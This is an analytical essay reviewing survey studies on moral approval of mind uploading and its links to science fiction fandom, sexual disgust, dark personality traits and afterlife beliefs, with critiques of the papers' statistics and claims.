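Science fiction hobbyism has the most consistent results in the paper, and the most natural explanation is familiarity. Someone who has come across uploaded minds in dozens of novels and films may find another unremarkable. Laakasuo and his colleagues favour this explanation, and in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* they wrote that exposure to science fiction "increases acceptance" of mind upload. Later in the article, they acknowledged that such studies have been mainly descriptive and have not explained why the associations exist.

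Approval of mind upload could also lead people to science fiction, since those who already like the idea of escaping the body or living for a very long time have a reason to seek out stories about it. Something else, such as a long-standing fascination with technology, could also explain both. General openness to new ideas is a less likely explanation because it did not predict approval in Study 1.

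The vignette is itself science fiction, and the participants read it after answering questions about how much they enjoy the genre. Fans may also have judged the scientist kindly because they liked the story or were used to going along with such premises, without holding any settled view about uploading.

Researchers could start to tell these explanations apart by scoring exposure and interest separately. A better test would be to randomly assign people to read either several stories about uploading or equally good stories about something else, then ask for their moral judgments some weeks later.

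## Later surveys and the search for an explanation

The 2018 paper's results on sexual disgust came only from Finland. Three years later, Laakasuo, Rodríguez Hannikainen and eight co-authors looked for the same link among 1,007 native English speakers recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. About 46% were men, and the average age was 37.6. The participants were a more varied group than the Finnish students in Study 3, but they were also volunteers rather than a random sample.

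Participants filled in the disgust scale and a questionnaire on "dark" personality traits. Then they judged 12 moral dilemmas, most of which involved harming or killing one person for the sake of others. In one, pushing a large stranger off a footbridge would stop a runaway trolley and save five workmen. Psychologists call accepting the sacrifice a utilitarian judgment, because it puts the outcome above the rule against killing. Finally, participants read about the scientist and rated what he did.

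The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with approval. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variation the two measures have in common.

| Measure | Correlation with approval | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual disgust | −0.32 | 10% |
| Utilitarian judgment | 0.26 | 7% |
| Machiavellianism | 0.18 | 3% |
| Psychopathy | 0.15 | 2% |
| Pathogen disgust | −0.08 | under 1% |
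| Narcissism | −0.01 | none |

Sexual disgust had the strongest link to approval, though a modest one. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 60% of people with above-average sexual disgust would give below-average approval, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

The small correlation for pathogen disgust (−0.08) probably comes from its overlap with sexual disgust, since the two correlate at 0.40. With sexual disgust held constant, the correlation becomes about +0.06, which is not distinguishable from zero. Study 2 had the same pattern.

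### Are selfish people drawn to uploading?

The team ran the survey mainly because of a worry in AI safety research. Some researchers see uploading as a route to artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities. The first person to upload might then develop superhuman abilities, and a callous or power-hungry person could use them to subjugate everyone else. Laakasuo and his co-authors wanted to know whether people with such personalities approve of uploading more than others do.

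Before collecting data, the researchers registered a prediction that people high in psychopathy would approve more of mind upload. Their registered model showed this link, but it was weak. The model also included a link between pathogen disgust and the dilemmas, which was not significant. When they removed that link, psychopathy no longer significantly predicted approval. They then replaced psychopathy with Machiavellianism, a calculating and manipulative outlook measured by items such as "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way", and found a clearer link to approval.

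The authors label this switch as exploratory in the article, but their abstract wrongly attributes the Machiavellianism result to a preregistered model. The registered model did not contain that trait. They reasoned afterwards that psychopaths are impulsive and would care little for a technology that brings power only in the long run. This explanation may be right, but the raw correlations of 0.18 and 0.15 are too close to distinguish in a sample of this size. When the team put all three dark traits into one model, only Machiavellianism was significant.

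In a footnote, the authors count six of their seven predicted links as correct, a total that must include the one for psychopathy. They put the odds of doing this by guesswork at about 1 in 546, assuming a one-in-three chance for each link. On that assumption, the correct chance of getting at least six right is 15/2,187, or about 1 in 146. Earlier research had already found several of the links they predicted.

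Laakasuo and Rodríguez Hannikainen concluded that their results "substantiate" the safety worry. This is too strong, mainly because the approval score does not show who would want to upload themselves. The closest of its nine items is about how appealing the scientist's decision was, and the team combined it with eight others about morality, anger, punishment and the law.

The story gives manipulative people another reason to approve. In the 2021 version, the scientist, Henry Willington, experiments on himself partly because getting permits for human experiments would take too long. Readers who think rules don't apply to them may forgive him for this even if they don't care about uploading.

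If a correlation of 0.18 holds across the whole range, the most approving tenth of participants would average only about 0.3 standard deviations above the mean on Machiavellianism. A defender of the study could reply that even a weak tendency might matter because the worry is about a handful of people. But who uploads first would also depend on money and access to the technology, which the survey didn't measure.

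Asking people what they would do themselves gives more direct evidence. Grinschgl, Berdnik and colleagues (2023), in *Who Wants to Enhance Their Cognitive Abilities?*, described eight ways of improving the mind to 257 German speakers and asked whether they would use each one. Mind upload was among the least popular, with an average rating of 2.61 on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers grouped it with drugs, brain stimulation, gene editing and brain-machine interfaces. Willingness to use the methods in this group had a correlation of 0.14 with Machiavellianism and 0.02 with psychopathy. The correlation with Machiavellianism was no longer significant once the model included age, education, gender and other personality traits.

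### Science fiction without purity

Grinschgl and colleagues also used a German translation of the Helsinki group's science fiction scale. Scores on it correlated at 0.27 with willingness to use the set of methods that included uploading, and were the strongest predictor in the final model. As in the Finnish studies, men were more accepting than women, but not once the model included science fiction scores.

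In 2018, participants answered the science fiction questionnaire before reading the story, which might have influenced their judgments. Grinschgl and her colleagues asked about science fiction only after presenting all eight methods, and they still found the link. It also held for people's own willingness, so it does not come only from fans being lenient towards a character in a story. The link is still only a correlation.

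Purity was a weaker predictor. It was associated with lower willingness to use memory training, brain-training games and neurofeedback (−0.17), but not after the researchers added age, personality and science fiction to the model. For the group of technologies that included uploading, the correlation was only −0.09 and not significant, so they left purity out of that regression. This is odd if concern for purity is about protecting the body, since gene editing and brain implants threaten the body much more than a memory app does.

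The study does not refute the Helsinki finding on purity. The article gives no correlation between purity and willingness to upload alone, and the interval for the whole group runs from −0.22 to 0.05, so a weak negative link is possible. Whether people condemn a technology on grounds of purity may also have little to do with whether they want it. Grinschgl and her colleagues suggest that purity might matter only for particular methods.

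*The shallow of your smile*, a study of 303 people's moral judgments of devices that transform a speaker's voice, shows a similar contrast. Participants who knew more science fiction found the open use of such devices more acceptable. Those who cared more about purity also leaned towards acceptance, although that result was not statistically significant. Familiarity with science fiction therefore seems to go with acceptance of new technology quite generally, while the role of purity varies by technology.

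### Belief in an afterlife

The 2018 studies did not measure beliefs about souls. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* partly fills this gap, but it uses the same 1,007 participants as the 2021 survey, so it is not a further independent test. Its analyses are also exploratory.

Participants chose one of six statements about what happens to the "conscious personality" when the body dies. Average approval was 4.58 among the 298 people who thought it ceases, 4.21 among the 369 who were uncertain, and 3.91 among the 340 who believed it survives in some form. Believers and disbelievers differed by about two-thirds of a point, or a little under half a standard deviation. The believers' average was just below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so they were divided over mind upload rather than hostile to it.

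This pattern fits the idea that people condemn uploading because they think it moves a soul. It fits equally well with the idea that they think a soul cannot enter a computer and the scientist has died. The researchers did not ask believers where they thought his soul had gone. Participants also answered the afterlife question after reading about a mind that outlives its body, which may have affected some of their answers.

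The team also measured existential mattering, the feeling that one's life is significant in the larger scheme of things. People who felt this more strongly approved less of mind upload (r = −0.19). A sense of purpose and a sense that life is understandable had much weaker links to approval, which disappeared once the model included mattering. The researchers suggest that people who expect to leave a legacy have less need of digital immortality. They also mention that people who feel they matter more tend to see the body as sacred, and so would see uploading as a violation of it. The second idea explains moral disapproval better, but the survey measured neither expected legacy nor belief in the body's sacredness.

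Among people with high mattering scores, those who were uncertain about an afterlife approved significantly less than disbelievers did. According to the paper, mattering also made significantly more difference among the uncertain than among disbelievers, but the published figures do not support this. The slopes are −0.28 (−0.43 to −0.12) for the uncertain and −0.18 (−0.35 to −0.01) for disbelievers, and a difference of 0.10 could easily be due to chance.

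### Why sexual disgust?

Laakasuo and his colleagues have proposed several explanations for the link between sexual disgust and condemnation of mind upload, some of which involve a third trait. To account for the whole correlation of −0.32 between sexual disgust and approval, such a trait must itself correlate with approval at least that strongly. Belief in an afterlife falls well short, since the group averages imply a correlation of only about 0.18. This threshold is not absolute, because an imprecise questionnaire can make a correlation look weaker than it is.

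In 2018, Laakasuo and colleagues suggested that people disapprove of turning a human mind into an object or a tool. Some items on the sexual disgust scale put the respondent in a similar position, such as finding out that someone you dislike has sexual fantasies about you, so the same people might dislike both.

The idea drew on earlier work with moral dilemmas. Laakasuo, Sundvall and Drosinou (2017), in *Individual Differences in Moral Disgust Do Not Predict Utilitarian Judgments*, gave the disgust scale and the 12 dilemmas to 1,391 people in Finland and the Netherlands (1,300 according to the abstract). They expected people with higher moral disgust, the dislike of lying and stealing, to be less willing to sacrifice someone. Moral disgust made no difference, but people with higher sexual disgust were clearly less willing (B = −0.34). This link appeared again in the 2021 survey, with a correlation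 of −0.25.

If an aversion to using people explained the condemnation of uploading, holding the dilemma answers constant should remove most of the link with sexual disgust. The published correlations allow a rough check:

(−0.32 + 0.26 × 0.25) / √((1 − 0.26²)(1 − 0.25²)) = −0.27

The link shrinks only from −0.32 to −0.27, and correcting for the imperfect reliability of the scales makes little difference. However, the dilemmas are an imperfect measure of this aversion, because someone may refuse to push the stranger out of respect for persons or simply out of reluctance to hurt anybody. The explanation also fits the story poorly, because most of the dilemmas involve harming somebody else, whereas the scientist chooses to experiment on himself. Only two of the seven sexual disgust items involve unwanted sexual attention to the respondent, while others are about pornography, oral sex and casual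 sex.

In *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading*, Laakasuo pointed out that nobody can have biological children with a digitised person. Digital minds could multiply by copying themselves, much as an amoeba divides, and sex would become obsolete. This would explain why people who are sensitive about sex object to mind upload.

The story does not mention sex, partners or children, so readers would have to work this out for themselves. The sexual disgust scale also has no questions about having children. The strongest evidence against the explanation comes from the brain-implant experiments by Koverola and colleagues, in which people with higher sexual disgust also condemned implants that improve memory, even though a better memory does not stop anyone from having children.

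Social conservatism might explain the link between sexual disgust and disapproval of mind upload, because socially conservative people tend to have higher sexual disgust and to dislike changes to the established order. Laakasuo and Rodríguez Hannikainen tested this by adding political orientation to their 2021 model, and the link remained. The 2018 models did not include political orientation, although the 2021 paper says they did.

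In the 2021 data, conservatives approved of mind upload less. The article prints the coefficient as positive and its test statistic as negative, so one of the signs is a mistake. The test statistics imply a correlation of roughly 0.15 between sexual disgust and conservatism, and a link of roughly 0.1 between conservatism and disapproval. Multiplying them gives 0.015, about a twentieth of the correlation between sexual disgust and disapproval. Political conservatism, at least as this survey measured it, therefore explains very little of that correlation.

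The measure was a single nine-point question, though, and a person can be left-wing about taxes but strict about sex. A narrower attitude, disapproval of unusual things that adults choose to do with their own bodies, might explain the results better. Most of the sexual disgust items describe consensual acts of this kind, and so does the story. This would explain why sexual disgust predicts condemnation while disgust at dirt or theft does not, and why the link extends to memory implants. This is a conjecture, because none of these surveys measured the attitude separately. The 2021 models also leave out religiosity, although the same participants answered questions about religion and the afterlife. Anyone with the full data could add those answers to a model with sexual disgust.

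In 2017, Laakasuo and colleagues proposed an evolutionary explanation. They argued that people look for kind and trustworthy long-term partners, and that someone willing to kill whenever doing so would save more lives would make a poor partner and parent. People who are choosy about mates might therefore also respect moral rules more. They offered this explanation "with the wisdom of hindsight", after their prediction about moral disgust had failed. The following year, they suggested that the upload results might point to a role for sexual selection in the evolution of moral judgment.

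Even if this explanation is right about the dilemmas, it does not explain why anyone would condemn the scientist, who harms nobody else and breaks no promise to a partner. It is also a claim about how a tendency arose over many generations, and many different histories could produce the same correlation between two questionnaires in living adults. The 2018 paper drew one prediction from it, that future studies should find meaningful gender differences. Other theories also predict such differences, and in the Finnish data much of the gender gap was associated with differences in science fiction hobbyism.

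Laakasuo said that his group had repeatedly found the link between sexual disgust and disapproval of uploading but could not work out "why on earth does the human mate selection mechanism predict disapproval". Dolan reported the remark in *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* (2021), an article for the psychology news site PsyPost. The book chapter *Moral psychology and artificial agents (part two)*, from the same year, nevertheless presents innate sexual disgust as the motive for condemning uploading. Even in his more cautious remark, Laakasuo assumes that the questionnaire measures a mechanism for choosing mates, but it might simply measure strict views about sex.
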